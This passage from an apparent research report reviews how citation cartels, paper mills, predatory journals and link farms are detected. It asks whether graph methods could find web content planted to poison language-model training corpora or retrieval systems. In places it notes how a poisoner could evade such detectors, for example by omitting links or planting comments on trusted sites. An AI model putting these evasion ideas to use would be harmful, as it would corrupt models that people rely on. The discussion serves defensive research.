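A detector can't find a donor whose references aren't in the database. OpenCitations relies heavily on the reference lists that publishers deposit with Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and some publishers deposit none. Mohasel Arjomandi tested the effect of this by trying to reproduce Clarivate's published self-citation figures. The open data came within ten percentage points of Clarivate's figure for 36 of the 50 journals whose reference lists were present. For the seven journals whose lists were absent, it showed no self-citation at all, which was not close to Clarivate's figure for any of them. Several of the journals Clarivate identified as stacking donors also lack reference lists in the open data.

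Other open databases have gaps too. For 16.8 million recent publications, OpenAlex had 586 million references and the Web of Science had 725 million, according to *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) found that references are missing more often for lower-impact journals and less prestigious institutions. Among articles from the Global South that fall below the median on both measures, 57% have no recorded references.

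Missing citation data makes a clean result hard to interpret. A journal may have no flag because it is not manipulating citations, or because the data omit the journals that cite it. The gaps could also distort the null model, which is fitted to the remaining citations. An audit should therefore report how complete the reference lists are for the journals it clears.

The opposite problem is that some citations in the data don't mean what detection methods assume. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) lets researchers download records of where species have been seen. It gives each download its own identifier, so an author can cite one item even when the records come from many datasets (22 in an example from GBIF's *Finding and accessing data*). In OpenCitations, these downloads have their own reference lists, which cite the datasets and taxonomic papers behind the records.

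These are legitimate acknowledgements, but Clarivate doesn't count them as journal citations. If included, they would have made up 14.4% of all window citations in 2020, concentrated in a few taxonomy journals. For *Zootaxa*, a very large journal of animal taxonomy, they would have been 99.8% of the total and pushed its estimated impact factor above 600. Mohasel Arjomandi removed them by counting only citations from items that belong to a journal. This fix is easy once someone has spotted the problem, but an automated search with no one checking the data could have mistaken citations from people downloading wildlife records for large-scale manipulation of *Zootaxa*.

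### What a flag proves

A flag shows that a journal received more citations than the null model can explain, but not that anyone arranged them or that the journal knew. Kojaku and colleagues don't call the new groups they found even candidate cartels without outside confirmation, and they say CIDRE should not replace expert judgement.

Mohasel Arjomandi looked for outside confirmation in a random sample of 196 flagged pairs, each consisting of a recipient and its largest source of excessive citations. The check looked for three signs:

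- one of the journals was on a Clarivate list,
- the two had the same publisher,
- or a tenth of the citing papers supplied at least half of the citations.

At least one sign was present in 28.1% of flagged pairs and 6.1% of comparison pairs. Mohasel Arjomandi treats the 28.1% as a lower bound on precision. That seems too generous, because most of the 28.1% comes from pairs that share a publisher, and journals from the same publisher often cite each other for good reasons.

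The citing papers may be better evidence. In a typical flagged pair, each citing paper cited the recipient about twice, against 1.28 times in comparison pairs, and the titles of the citing and cited papers were less similar. If a shared narrow subject explained the extra citations, the titles should have been more similar. But the comparison pairs didn't come from the same fields as the flagged pairs, so this is suggestive at most.

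Clarivate's lists are also an imperfect standard, because a journal's numbers can be distorted even if it did nothing wrong. In 2019 Clarivate left *Bone Research* out of its rankings because stacking by three nanotechnology and biomaterials journals had distorted its 2018 citation figures. A fourth journal had shown the same pattern in 2017. Clarivate's *Our suppression principles* says the company found no anomaly in the content, citations or authorships of *Bone Research*. The more likely beneficiaries were three authors with highly cited papers there, each of whom had links to the editorial board of at least one of the citing journals. The recipient-centred test has the same limitation, since it flags the journal that gained citations.

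Clarivate suppressed *Zootaxa* for self-citation in 2020 but reversed the decision later that year, according to MDWiki, a wiki encyclopedia. The journal publishes so much of the work in its field that it can hardly avoid citing itself. Clarivate's 2025 suppression of *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* as a stacking donor remains in dispute. The journal's publisher, Wiley, appealed and told Retraction Watch that an internal investigation had found "no integrity issues". The publisher of the recipient journal attributed the citations to an overlap in subject.

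The length of Clarivate's list of suppressed journals depends on the company's rules and coverage as well as on how journals behave. Clarivate suppressed 33 journals in 2020 and three in 2022, then 17 in 2024 after it had added 7,200 journals to its coverage, according to Retraction Watch (2024). It also changed its method for self-citation in 2020 and doesn't publish exact thresholds. A journal's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence of innocence, so nobody can calculate a proper false positive rate for CIDRE or its successor from these lists.

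## How are paper mills and predatory journals caught?

A paper mill is a business that sells authorship of fabricated or low-quality papers. A predatory journal charges authors to publish their papers but doesn't properly peer-review them. Investigators mostly catch both by looking for something that supposedly unrelated papers or journals share, such as an editor, an image or an odd phrase. They seldom catch either by counting citations.

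Searching for reused images is in one respect more promising for the web than CIDRE, which would find nothing if a poisoner left out the links. A shared image connects two papers even if neither cites the other, and a mill has a reason to reuse images because it saves work.

Paper mills need to limit the work they put into each paper because they charge too little to fund much original research, even when they sell several author positions per paper. *BuyTheBy* (2026) is a dataset of 18,710 paper mill advertisements with 51,812 prices. A first-author position costs a median of nearly $800, according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*.

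### Editors who accept too many bad papers

The broadest study of such traces is *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025). It uses 47,387 retraction records, comments on 105,325 articles from PubPeer (a site where readers report problems in published papers), and a list of 32,786 suspected paper mill products.

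Richardson and colleagues began with PLOS ONE, a general science journal that names the editor who handled each article. It had published 276,956 articles by November 2023 and has retracted 702 of them. They compared the number of retracted articles each of its 18,329 editors had handled with the number expected from the journal's retraction rate in the same years.

Suppose an editor accepted 100 articles in years when the retraction rate was 0.25%. The expected number of retractions is 0.25, and the chance of three or more by luck is only about 0.2%. But if all 18,329 editors had accepted 100 articles each, about 40 of them would have three or more by luck. Richardson and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, as CIDRE does.

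They found 22 editors with unusually many retracted articles and 33 with unusually many articles that had drawn PubPeer comments. They also looked for authors whose papers went to these editors unusually often, and some of those authors were PLOS ONE editors themselves. Forty-five editors stood out on at least one of these measures. These editors made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Nearly 6% of the articles they handled were retracted, against about 0.2% for everyone else.

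Some of this concentration results from the test itself, which selected many of these editors because of their retractions. The connections between the editors are better evidence. One group of editors in four countries served between 2020 and 2023 and sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles the group accepted, and the retraction notices are nearly identical.

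The test is weaker than its p-values suggest. It treats retractions as independent, but they aren't if a journal that finds one bad paper then checks the same editor's other papers. It also ignores differences between fields, and retraction rates vary a lot even within RNA biology. Richardson and colleagues found a rate of about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and a peak of about 4% for papers on long noncoding RNAs. They had enough data to repeat the editor test in only one field, cell biology, and their conclusions held there.

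They also tested for suspiciously fast acceptance, within 30 days of submission, and flagged 88 editors. But PLOS ONE had at one time encouraged its editors to be quick, so some of the 88 may have been fast for that reason.

The same approach found 53 editors with unusually many retracted articles at ten journals published by Hindawi. For conferences run by IEEE, the engineering association, Richardson and colleagues treated each conference as a single editor. They report 205 anomalous conferences in the abstract of *Scale and Resilience in Organizations Enabling Systematic Scientific Fraud*.

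All of this depends on somebody having already retracted or criticised some of the papers. The editor then leads investigators to the rest.

### Papers that share images

Duplicated images link papers more directly. Richardson and colleagues used PubPeer reports to build a network in which each node is a paper and each edge joins two papers that share an image. They dropped any cluster that had fewer than 30 papers or in which a spot check of five edges found an incorrect one. This left 2,213 papers and 4,188 edges in 20 separate clusters, the largest with 622 papers.

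They then divided the clusters into smaller groups with a stochastic block model. CIDRE uses this type of model to estimate normal citation numbers, but here the blocks themselves are the suspected groups. Looking for dense groups is much safer in this network than in a citation network because each edge is already suspicious. Two honest papers on different experiments have few reasons to contain the same picture.

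If a mill makes papers in batches from a bank of images, the papers in a group should appear at about the same time and with the same publishers. Richardson and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy, which is low when most papers fall in a few years or come from a few publishers. In nearly every group large enough to test, the years and publishers were far more concentrated than expected by chance.

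That fits batch production, probably with help from people at some of the journals. It may also partly reflect how volunteers search, since someone who finds one duplicate might then check the same journal and year. The journals have been slow to act, and have retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the network.

### Tortured phrases and templates

Some mills run existing papers through paraphrasing software to get past plagiarism checks. The software swaps technical terms for near-synonyms, so "signal to noise" becomes "flag to commotion". *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac et al., 2021) gave these substitutions their name and proposed searching the whole literature for them.

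The resulting tool, the Problematic Paper Screener, listed 6,545 known phrases by early 2025 and had found them in 18,582 documents, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). The method is simple and needs no graph, but it produces one because each phrase connects all the papers that contain it. Richardson and colleagues found at least seven IEEE conference series, each lasting three years or more, with an abnormal number of papers containing tortured phrases every year.

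People still have to check the flagged papers, because a paper can contain the phrases for a good reason. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), which is about tortured phrases in data visualization research, quotes so many that its author expected the screener to flag it. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (Cabanac, 2022) describes how people reassess flagged papers and add any new phrases to the list.

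Finding new tortured phrases automatically is harder. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) caught 87% of them with 61% precision, so about four in ten of the phrases it flagged were ordinary wording.

Mills also reuse templates, changing only the disease or the molecule. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model to recognise these templates from titles and abstracts. Their training data came from 2,202 retracted paper mill papers and 2,202 presumably genuine ones. The model's accuracy was 0.91, and it flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers, or 9.87%.

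It is hard to know how many of those papers are innocent. The test sets were half mill papers and half controls, so an accuracy of 0.91 means that the error rates for the two halves average about 9%. Scancar and colleagues set the threshold to keep false positives low, so the error rate for innocent papers should be well below 9%. A rate of 9% would account for nearly all of the 9.87%, and even a rate of 3% would wrongly flag roughly 75,000 papers.

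The controls are another problem. Many came from Nordic institutions or four elite journals, so the model may partly have learned to recognise where a paper was written or how ambitious it was. Scancar and colleagues added papers from China and Taiwan to reduce this bias, but the model still flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, and some of those flags could be due to style. The team describes a flag as a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct.

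### Co-authors who never work together again

Co-authorship can also reveal a mill's customers. Researchers normally write with their supervisors, colleagues and students, many of whom also write with each other. People who buy places on the same paper are usually strangers, and probably won't publish together again. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, used this difference to search Dimensions, a database owned by their employer, Digital Science.

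Their main measure is the clustering coefficient, the share of a researcher's co-authors who have also written with each other. For a researcher with N co-authors, among whom L pairs have written together,

> clustering coefficient = 2L ÷ (N(N − 1))

Someone who buys a place on 20 papers in a year, each with four other authors who appear on none of the rest, has 80 co-authors. Each paper connects six pairs of them, so L is 120 and the coefficient is 240 ÷ (80 × 79), or about 0.04. A researcher whose eight co-authors have all written with one another has a coefficient of 1.

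A low coefficient can be innocent. Statisticians, for example, often help many unrelated teams. Porter and McIntosh therefore selected only researchers who

- had been publishing for less than ten years,
- published more than 20 papers in one calendar year,
- had a co-author network with a very rare combination of size and clustering,
- and worked mostly with other people who were early in their careers.

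They then kept only those in the largest group connected by joint papers. If many people buy from the same mills, some should end up on papers together by chance. An unusual but honest researcher should usually be outside the group.

This last step made a large difference. Porter and McIntosh checked their results against papers that the Problematic Paper Screener had flagged for tortured phrases or for citing other problematic papers. Among the selected researchers, 16% of those in the connected group had written at least one flagged paper, compared with 1% of those outside it. An odd profile was thus weak evidence alone but much stronger evidence when the researcher was connected to others with odd profiles, which is probably the best argument in this field for using a graph.

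Of the screener's 3,739 papers from 2020 to 2022, 10% had one of the selected researchers as an author, compared with 1.2% of randomly chosen papers. The screener analyzes text and the network method doesn't, so the overlap is good evidence that both detect something real.

Porter and McIntosh conclude that their method does not produce many false positives, but it flags 1.2% of all papers, which is a lot. Suppose that 2% of published papers came from mills, the estimate they quote for submissions, and that the method caught 10% of them. The mill papers it caught would be 0.2% of all papers, so about five in six of the flagged papers would not have come from a mill. That figure is rough, but it is a good reason to investigate before acting, as Porter and McIntosh recommend. They kept the researchers' names private because a false accusation could do harm.

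The method also misses mills that sell a complete paper to one local team, because the team's co-author network looks normal. And it depends on matching each paper to the right person. If the database merges two people with similar names, an innocent researcher can look suspicious. A customer who registers a new identity for each paper can go undetected.

### What happens when a journal is delisted

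Catching a journal doesn't necessarily stop the business that uses it. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) sells help with conferences, theses and journal publication. Its website lists the journals in which it guarantees publication, and Richardson and colleagues tracked changes to the list using Internet Archive copies. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and 188 journals appeared on it at some point.

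Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, indexed 39 of the journals that ARDA listed in 2020. It later dropped a third of them (13), compared with 0.5% of all indexed journals active that year. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of journals that Scopus had dropped, then replaced them with new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this journal hopping. Many customers get credit only for papers in indexed journals, so a delisted journal loses its value to ARDA, but ARDA can continue its business through other journals.

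Articles outside a journal's subject are another sign. One of ARDA's listed journals, on HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals that Richardson and colleagues checked thoroughly, the share of articles outside the journal's stated subject ranged from 34.0% to 98.7%.

Delisting is also slow compared with the growth of the problem. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper mill products doubles every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted articles and 15 years for all articles. At these rates, suspected mill papers would increase 16-fold in six years, while the literature as a whole would grow by about a third. The 1.5-year estimate includes only detected papers, so better detection may explain part of the growth. But Scopus and the Web of Science each drop only about a hundred journals a year, and roughly ten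 times as many journals publish suspected mill papers.

### Screening for predatory journals

Predatory publishers move similarly. When one journal is caught, another appears, usually from the same company with a new name and website, says computer scientist Daniel Acuña in University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025). Zhuang, Liang and Acuña tried to speed up the search for questionable journals with a classifier in *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals* (2025).

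They took their labels from the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), whose volunteers vet journals and remove those that break its rules. The training data were 12,869 journals in the directory and 2,536 that it had removed for questionable practices, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect 'predatory' journals*. The classifier can use

- the content of the journal's website, such as whether it lists an editorial board of real researchers,
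- the site's appearance and underlying code,
- and bibliometric patterns, including the number of articles, the authors' affiliations and how often they cite themselves.

The code is the most useful of these for the web. In Beadle's interview *AI Helps Spot 1,000 "Questionable" Journals*, Acuña cites research suggesting that some companies generate journals with software and, when caught, start new ones on the same code. But many sites block automated visits, so for the large screening his team left out the features that were hard to collect and relied on the bibliometric ones.

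The classifier screened 15,191 open-access journals and flagged 1,437. Physics World reports that 345 of these were false positives and that the classifier missed about 1,780 questionable journals. Accounts of the study disagree about where the 345 came from. Beadle attributes the figure to an audit by human experts, while the university says experts reviewed only a subset of the flagged journals. Lius, in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, describes the figure as a projection. The team used cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest, to estimate that about 75% of the flags would be correct, then applied that rate to the new journals.

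The figure of 345 is almost certainly an estimate, since Acuña gives the expected error as around 24%, and 24% of 1,437 is 345. Institut Pasteur's summary of the study (2025) also describes it as an estimate. The 1,780 is presumably an estimate too, since an actual count would require vetting all 13,754 journals that the classifier passed.

Acuña calls the 24% a false positive rate, but it is the share of flagged journals that are innocent. The reported figures imply the following:

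| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1,092 ÷ 1,437 | 76% |
| Share of questionable journals caught | 1,092 ÷ 2,872 | 38% |
| False positive rate | 345 ÷ 12,319 | 2.8% |
| Base rate | 2,872 ÷ 15,191 | 19% |

The precision is respectable mainly because questionable journals are common in this set. If only 1% of journals were questionable, the same error rates would give a precision of about 12%. The projection also assumes that the new journals resemble the training data, and only about 2,000 of the new journals are in the DOAJ.

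The classifier tends to wrongly flag discontinued journals, book series misclassified as journals in the data, and the journals of small societies with little online presence, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Tool Flags Predatory Journals, Building a Firewall for Science*. A search for planted content could wrongly flag abandoned and amateur websites in the same way. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* (2026) warns that crude design and poor language no longer reliably identify a predatory journal, because generative AI can quickly produce a polished website.

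### Which of these traces could exist on the web?

Each method depends on a resource that is easier for the operator to reuse than to replace. Some of these resources have obvious counterparts on the web.

| Shared resource | Possible counterpart on the web | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The same image on supposedly separate sites | Close, but innocent reuse is common |
| Template or paraphrasing software | The same sentence patterns or odd substitutions | Close |
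| Website code | The same code on supposedly separate sites | Nearly identical |
| Editor | An account that posts or approves content on a platform | Only on some platforms |
| Customer list | Clients of an agency that plants content for several of them | Only for commercial operators |
| Broker's list of journals | Sites where a seller advertises placements | Only for commercial operators |

A shared picture in two experimental papers is suspicious, but thousands of unrelated websites can use the same stock photo. An image network of websites would therefore need a null model of how often unrelated sites share images, which Richardson and colleagues could largely do without. A network based on shared website code would need a null model too, because many honest sites run on the same software.

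A site that the attacker owns has no equivalent of a journal editor, since nobody else has to approve the text. The idea could still work for forums, encyclopedias and comment sections, where accounts have histories.

The customer list is the least likely to carry over to web text. Porter and McIntosh's method works because customers want their own names on the papers, and investigators can check real people's careers. Someone planting text to influence a language model can invent authors or omit them. An agency working for many clients might still be detectable if the same group of sites kept promoting the same unrelated companies, but an attacker with a single aim would leave no such pattern.

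Most of these methods also started from cases that people had already flagged through retractions, PubPeer comments or removals from the DOAJ. Web pages aren't retracted, so a web detector would need another source of known cases, such as sites that investigators have attributed to an influence campaign, or would have to work without any.

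## What would take the place of a citation on the web?

Five kinds of connection could replace the citation: hyperlinks, copied text, similar meaning, shared hosting or tracking codes, and synchronised publishing. Researchers have tested hyperlinks on the largest scale, and have used link graphs to find real networks of sites with a hidden common owner. But a poisoner needs links much less than a cartel needs citations.

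### Five candidate edges

| Edge | Cost of observing it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperlink | Low for a graph of whole domains, which Common Crawl publishes; higher for a full list of the links to one site | Sister sites, lists of favourite blogs, directories, automatic credits to a web host |
| Copied text | Low, because developers already search for duplicates | News agency stories, press releases, product descriptions, legal notices |
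| Similar meaning | Higher, because a model has to process every document | Many people writing about the same event |
| Shared host or tracking code | Moderate, because it takes network records or the original page code | Large hosting companies, agencies that run many clients' sites |
| Synchronised publishing | Moderate, because it takes reliable dates or frequent crawls | Breaking news, embargoes, press releases |

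Hyperlinks are the closest match. Like a citation, a link points from one document to another, and somebody usually chose to make it. But an author normally cites a paper once per article, while a link in a site's menu or footer appears on every page, so a single decision can produce a million links.

Copied text takes little computation to find because a computer can reduce each passage to a short code and look for matching codes. Developers do this to remove duplicates, but that also removes the evidence of copying, so anyone who wants to use copying as an edge between sites has to record which sites shared a passage first. An attacker can avoid an exact match by rewording each copy, so it helps to compare meaning as well. A similarity graph can join documents that make the same claim in different words, but it also joins honest reports of the same election result.

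Sharing a host is only informative if the host is small. Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2021), in *No Calm in The Storm*, identified 324 websites devoted to QAnon, a US conspiracy theory, spread over 75 hosting providers. Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com), Google and Cloudflare hosted 150 of them. So many unrelated sites use these companies that sharing one is almost no evidence of a connection. Another 11 were with Vanwatech, a little-known provider that had taken on the message board 8kun after Cloudflare dropped 8kun's predecessor. Sharing Vanwatech is much more unusual, though it may only mean that other companies had turned the sites away. A null model for hosting would have to account for the size of the host, as CIDRE does for the size of the journal.

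A tracking code is probably better evidence. It is an account number in the page's code that an analytics or advertising company uses to identify whose visitors to count. Two sites with the same code usually report to the same account, which suggests they have the same owner. But some web agencies use one account for all their clients, and some amateurs copy a page template with someone else's code still in it. Text extraction strips the code out, so an investigator has to go back to the original pages.

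Timing is the hardest to observe well. An operator can put any date on a page, and a crawl that visits a site once a month can't show that 50 sites published within the same hour. Timing is probably most useful for checking a candidate group already found through another kind of edge.

### A poisoner may not need links

A citation cartel would lose its reward if its members stopped citing one another, but a poisoner benefits when a model trains on the planted text or retrieves it, whether or not the planted pages link to one another.

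The attacker may still need some links. Crawlers find many new pages by following links, so a new site needs at least one incoming link or another way to be discovered. A comment on someone else's page needs no new link, because the crawler will visit that page anyway. When the target is a retrieval system, a document placed in a company's files or an encyclopedia can work without links from other websites. Links matter more if the system uses a web search engine, because search engines use them to rank pages. Link graphs should therefore be more useful against poisoning through web search than against poisoning of a pretraining corpus.

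Scholarly papers are an exception. Many pretraining corpora contain them, and an auditor can look up their references in a citation database even if the corpus has only the text. CIDRE and the other citation methods would then work as they do now, with the same gaps in the data. They would find papers from journals with inflated metrics, and a developer may want to leave those papers out. But someone who planted a false paper only to influence a model would not need citations, unless the target was a research tool that ranks papers by citation count.

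### Link farms and trust

Search engines created a reward for links in the late 1990s. Google's PageRank algorithm gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it:

> score of p = α × Σ (score of q ÷ number of links on q) + (1 − α) ÷ N

The sum runs over the pages q that link to p, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. The last term gives every page a small starting score, so anyone who creates thousands of pages and links them all to one target can raise the target's score. A link farm, a densely connected group of sites built for this purpose, is the web's nearest equivalent to a citation cartel because its links are both the source of the benefit and the evidence.

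To find link farms, Wu and Davison (2005), in *Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages*, marked a page as spam if at least three other domains both linked to it and received links from it. They then marked any page that linked to at least three marked pages, since members of a farm have to link to each other for the farm to work. Of 140 Yahoo search queries, 68% returned at least one marked page in the top 200 results, and about 9% returned one in the top ten.

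The rule is as easy to apply as the fixed threshold of ten citations that Fister and colleagues used for authors, and it has the same weakness. Four hobbyists who recommend each other's sites would meet it. Wu and Davison could tolerate some of these mistakes because they only reduced the weight of links between marked pages before ranking the results, so an innocent site lost only the boost from those links. Reducing the weight of links would not remove planted text from a training corpus. The developer would have to remove the text itself, so each mistake would exclude an innocent site from the corpus.

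The alternative is to start with good sites and work outwards. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen assumed that good pages seldom link to bad ones. They examined 1,250 sites by hand and chose 178 trustworthy ones, mostly run by identifiable institutions, as seeds. TrustRank uses the PageRank formula but replaces the last term with (1 − α) ÷ 178 for each seed and zero for every other site. Trust flows from the seeds along links and weakens with each step.

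Gyöngyi and colleagues applied TrustRank to 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They divided the sites into 20 bands by PageRank, each with 5% of the total score, and made TrustRank bands with the same numbers of sites. In a hand-checked sample, nearly 20% of the sites in the second PageRank band were spam, while the top five TrustRank bands contained almost none. This is a good result for a search engine because its users rarely look past the first few results.

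TrustRank is less useful as a filter for a corpus. If a developer kept only the sites in the top ten TrustRank bands, 86% of the sample sites kept would be good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, but 45% of the good sites would be lost. The sample's labels may also be biased, because one of TrustRank's designers decided which sites were spam.

Two cases that TrustRank couldn't handle matter for poisoning. First, 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they received a score of zero whether they were good or bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues didn't consider this critical because a search engine would rank such sites low anyway, but a model can learn from a page regardless of its rank unless the developer filters by rank. Second, they had to leave sites that host personal web pages out of their evaluation, because so many people write on such a site that it is neither good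 nor bad as a whole. A comment planted on a respected site poses the same problem, because it inherits the site's score.

### Links between misinformation sites

More recent studies have used link graphs to find sites that publish false or misleading news. Four are especially relevant to coordinated content, though none involved a language model's training data.

In *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers*, Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues (2021) combined four public lists into a set of 1,059 misinformation sites. They compared these with 1,059 of the most visited sites and followed the links on every home page that still worked.

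| Links from | To misinformation sites | To popular sites | To unlabelled sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation sites | 17.90% | 4.37% | 77.74% |
| Popular sites | 0.62% | 13.45% | 85.94% |

The difference between 17.90% and 0.62% is partly due to the choice of comparison sites. ESPN, Adobe and Salesforce have little reason to link to a small political or health site of any kind. Small, honest sites on the same subjects would have made a fairer comparison. The popular sites also sent 13.45% of their links to each other, so misinformation sites aren't the only ones that tend to link within their group.

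The most useful finding came from looking at individual groups. Almost all the possible links existed among eight health and science sites with addresses ending in .news, and registration records showed that one company, Webseed LLC, owned them all. When Sehgal and colleagues also followed the links on the pages that the home pages linked to, the group grew to 102 sites with the same owner. They also found three political sites that all linked to each other. On paper, these belonged to three companies, but the researchers traced all three to one man.

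This is the sort of discovery a poisoning detector should make. The links suggested a group, and the ownership records confirmed it. Visual inspection picked out these groups. An ordinary community detection algorithm also found some interesting ones, including a group of eight sites, three of which appeared to be controlled by Russian intelligence. But misinformation sites were a minority in two of the five largest communities it found.

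Hanley and colleagues used links to build their list of QAnon sites. They began with two message boards, 8kun and Voat, and looked for sites with similar connections. Their measure of similarity was

> overlap of x and y = number of sites connected to both ÷ the smaller of the two sites' numbers of connections

Dividing by the smaller number keeps a small site from looking unlike a large one just because it has fewer connections. On average, QAnon sites had an overlap of 0.50 with 8kun, and other sites that exchanged links with the boards had 0.33. The measure separates the two groups only partly, so the researchers used it only to cut about 3,000 candidates to 600. They then checked these by hand and ended up with 324 sites, so at best about half of the 600 were correct.

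They also tried to distinguish misinformation sites from mainstream news sites by their links to QAnon sites and to other sites in the same network. QAnon sites linked to nearly the same proportion of each group, 148 of 167 mainstream news sites and 168 of 189 misinformation sites. But 40% of the misinformation sites linked to at least one QAnon site, compared with 22% of the mainstream ones. On average, misinformation sites linked to 4.5 QAnon sites and mainstream sites linked to 0.8.

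A classifier trained on 490 such connections reached an AUC of 0.919, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen misinformation site higher than a randomly chosen mainstream site 91.9% of the time. Adding details of each site's name, registration and network raised the AUC to 0.988.

The test set had only about 107 sites, with slightly more misinformation sites than mainstream ones. Hanley and colleagues note that an earlier detector based only on registration and network details had a precision of 5% when its designers deployed it. The same details reached an AUC of about 0.85 on this roughly balanced test set, so a respectable AUC is a poor guide to how many flags would be correct on the open web.

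### Links that nobody asked for

Williams and Carley (2023), in *Search engine manipulation to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*, studied links that were probably placed to influence search rankings. They chose the websites of eight Russian, eight European and eight conservative US think tanks, plus those of seven outlets that the US State Department had identified as Kremlin proxies. For each of the 31 websites, they bought link data from the company Ahrefs listing the sites that linked to it most, up to 1,000.

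The seven proxy outlets together received 30.8 million links, more than the 24 think tanks combined. Global Research alone received 22.1 million, including 6.6 million from a single site with no contact details or advertising. Williams and Carley inspected the 15 sites that supplied the most links and judged 13 suspicious because they spread pro-Kremlin propaganda or linked to little else.

To find sites that benefited from the same linkers, they calculated an overlap for each pair of the 31:

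> overlap of u and v = Σ min(links from i to u, links from i to v)

The sum runs over every site that links to both u and v. A blog that links to u 100 times and to v 40 times adds 40 to the sum. The strongest overlaps were among the proxy outlets, as expected from a common link scheme. This measure is useful because it can connect two sites that never link to each other.

However, it also connected some of the proxy outlets to US think tanks. One blog had linked almost exactly 102,200 times each to the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and a Kremlin proxy called New Eastern Outlook. Nothing suggests that the two think tanks arranged this. A site can't control who links to it, just as *Bone Research* couldn't control who cited it. The counts may also match because the blog repeats one list of links on every page, which is another reason to count linking pages or sites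 with care.

The links may not have helped the proxy outlets much. For their best search phrases, the outlets had an average position of 34 on Google, against 7 for the US think tanks and 11 for the European ones. Williams and Carley think Google was penalising the outlets, but couldn't tell whether it was doing so based on their links or on a list of known propaganda sites. They warn that if Google was using links, it might also be penalising small innocent sites.

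### A graph neural network for news sites

The largest of the four studies, *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024), used 3,211 news domains labelled reliable or unreliable, mostly by the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. Because Ahrefs charges for its data, the researchers collected only the ten sites that linked most to each domain and the ten sites that each domain linked to most. They gave every domain 24 attributes, such as its total number of incoming links and how many came from universities.

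They then trained a graph neural network, which classifies each domain using its own attributes and those of its neighbours. The table compares it with the best ordinary classifier, which used only each domain's own attributes. F1 combines precision with the share of unreliable sites caught, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 84% | 0.82 |
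| Best classifier without neighbours | 83.5% | 0.76 |
| Calling every site reliable | about 63% | 0 |

The graph improved F1 but barely changed accuracy. If the test sites had the same mix as the full set, these figures imply that the graph network caught nearly every unreliable site and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the reliable ones. The ordinary classifier would have caught about 71% of the unreliable sites and wrongly flagged about 9% of the reliable ones. A developer who didn't want to lose reliable sites might well prefer the ordinary classifier.

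The network did best with outgoing links. Carragher and colleagues suggest these may reflect a site's intentions better because the site controls them. That control also makes them easier to fake. *Explaining Website Reliability by Visualizing Hyperlink Connectivity* (Lee, Afroz and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that shows readers how a site connects to others. The tool hides outgoing links by default because a dubious site can link to many reputable ones to look credible.

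Carragher and colleagues also searched for sites that weren't on any list. They first looked for probable link schemes, defined as sites with at least 400,000 links to unreliable domains and at least three such domains among their targets. They found 270 of these and collected the sites that the schemes linked to most. The ordinary classifier estimated how common unreliable sites were in several sets of domains:

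| Set of domains | Estimated share unreliable |
|---|---|
| Random sample from Common Crawl | 0.1% |
| All neighbours of the labelled sites | 10% |
| Sites that the link schemes linked to | 29% |
| News sites among these | 49% |

Following the schemes is thus a far better way to find unreliable sites than sampling the web at random, although the classifier that produced the estimates was also trained on link data.

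After further filtering, about 2,000 candidates remained. Two researchers independently checked a sample of 200 and found that 47% were unreliable, while 42% weren't news sites. The method is useful for making a list to review, but would be a poor basis for deleting text automatically.

### Unreliable sites and coordinated sites

The labels in these studies don't describe coordination. One person's blog can be unreliable without any coordination. QAnon sites link to each other because their owners share a belief, and most of the owners may never have been in contact. A group of 50 sites planted to promote a company is coordinated, but it could contain mostly accurate text and never appear on a misinformation list. A classifier that identified unreliable news perfectly would wrongly flag the blog and the QAnon sites as coordinated, and could miss the planted sites.

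Labels also influence which sites a search finds. Carragher and colleagues found that 90% of the domains they took from their lists had US internet addresses, as did 80% of the domains they discovered. The news sites they discovered were mostly far right, like many of the unreliable sites on the original lists. A search that starts from US political news will probably find more US political news rather than planted product reviews or software advice.

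The lists also go out of date. On three of the four unmaintained lists from 2017 to 2019, only 35% to 44% of the domains were still in use. Carragher and colleagues dropped domains with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, mainly to remove dead ones, but this also removed more than 500 live sites. Their classifier was therefore not trained on sites with few incoming links, and a poisoner's sites may have few as well. A pretraining corpus built from old crawls may also still contain text from sites that have disappeared.

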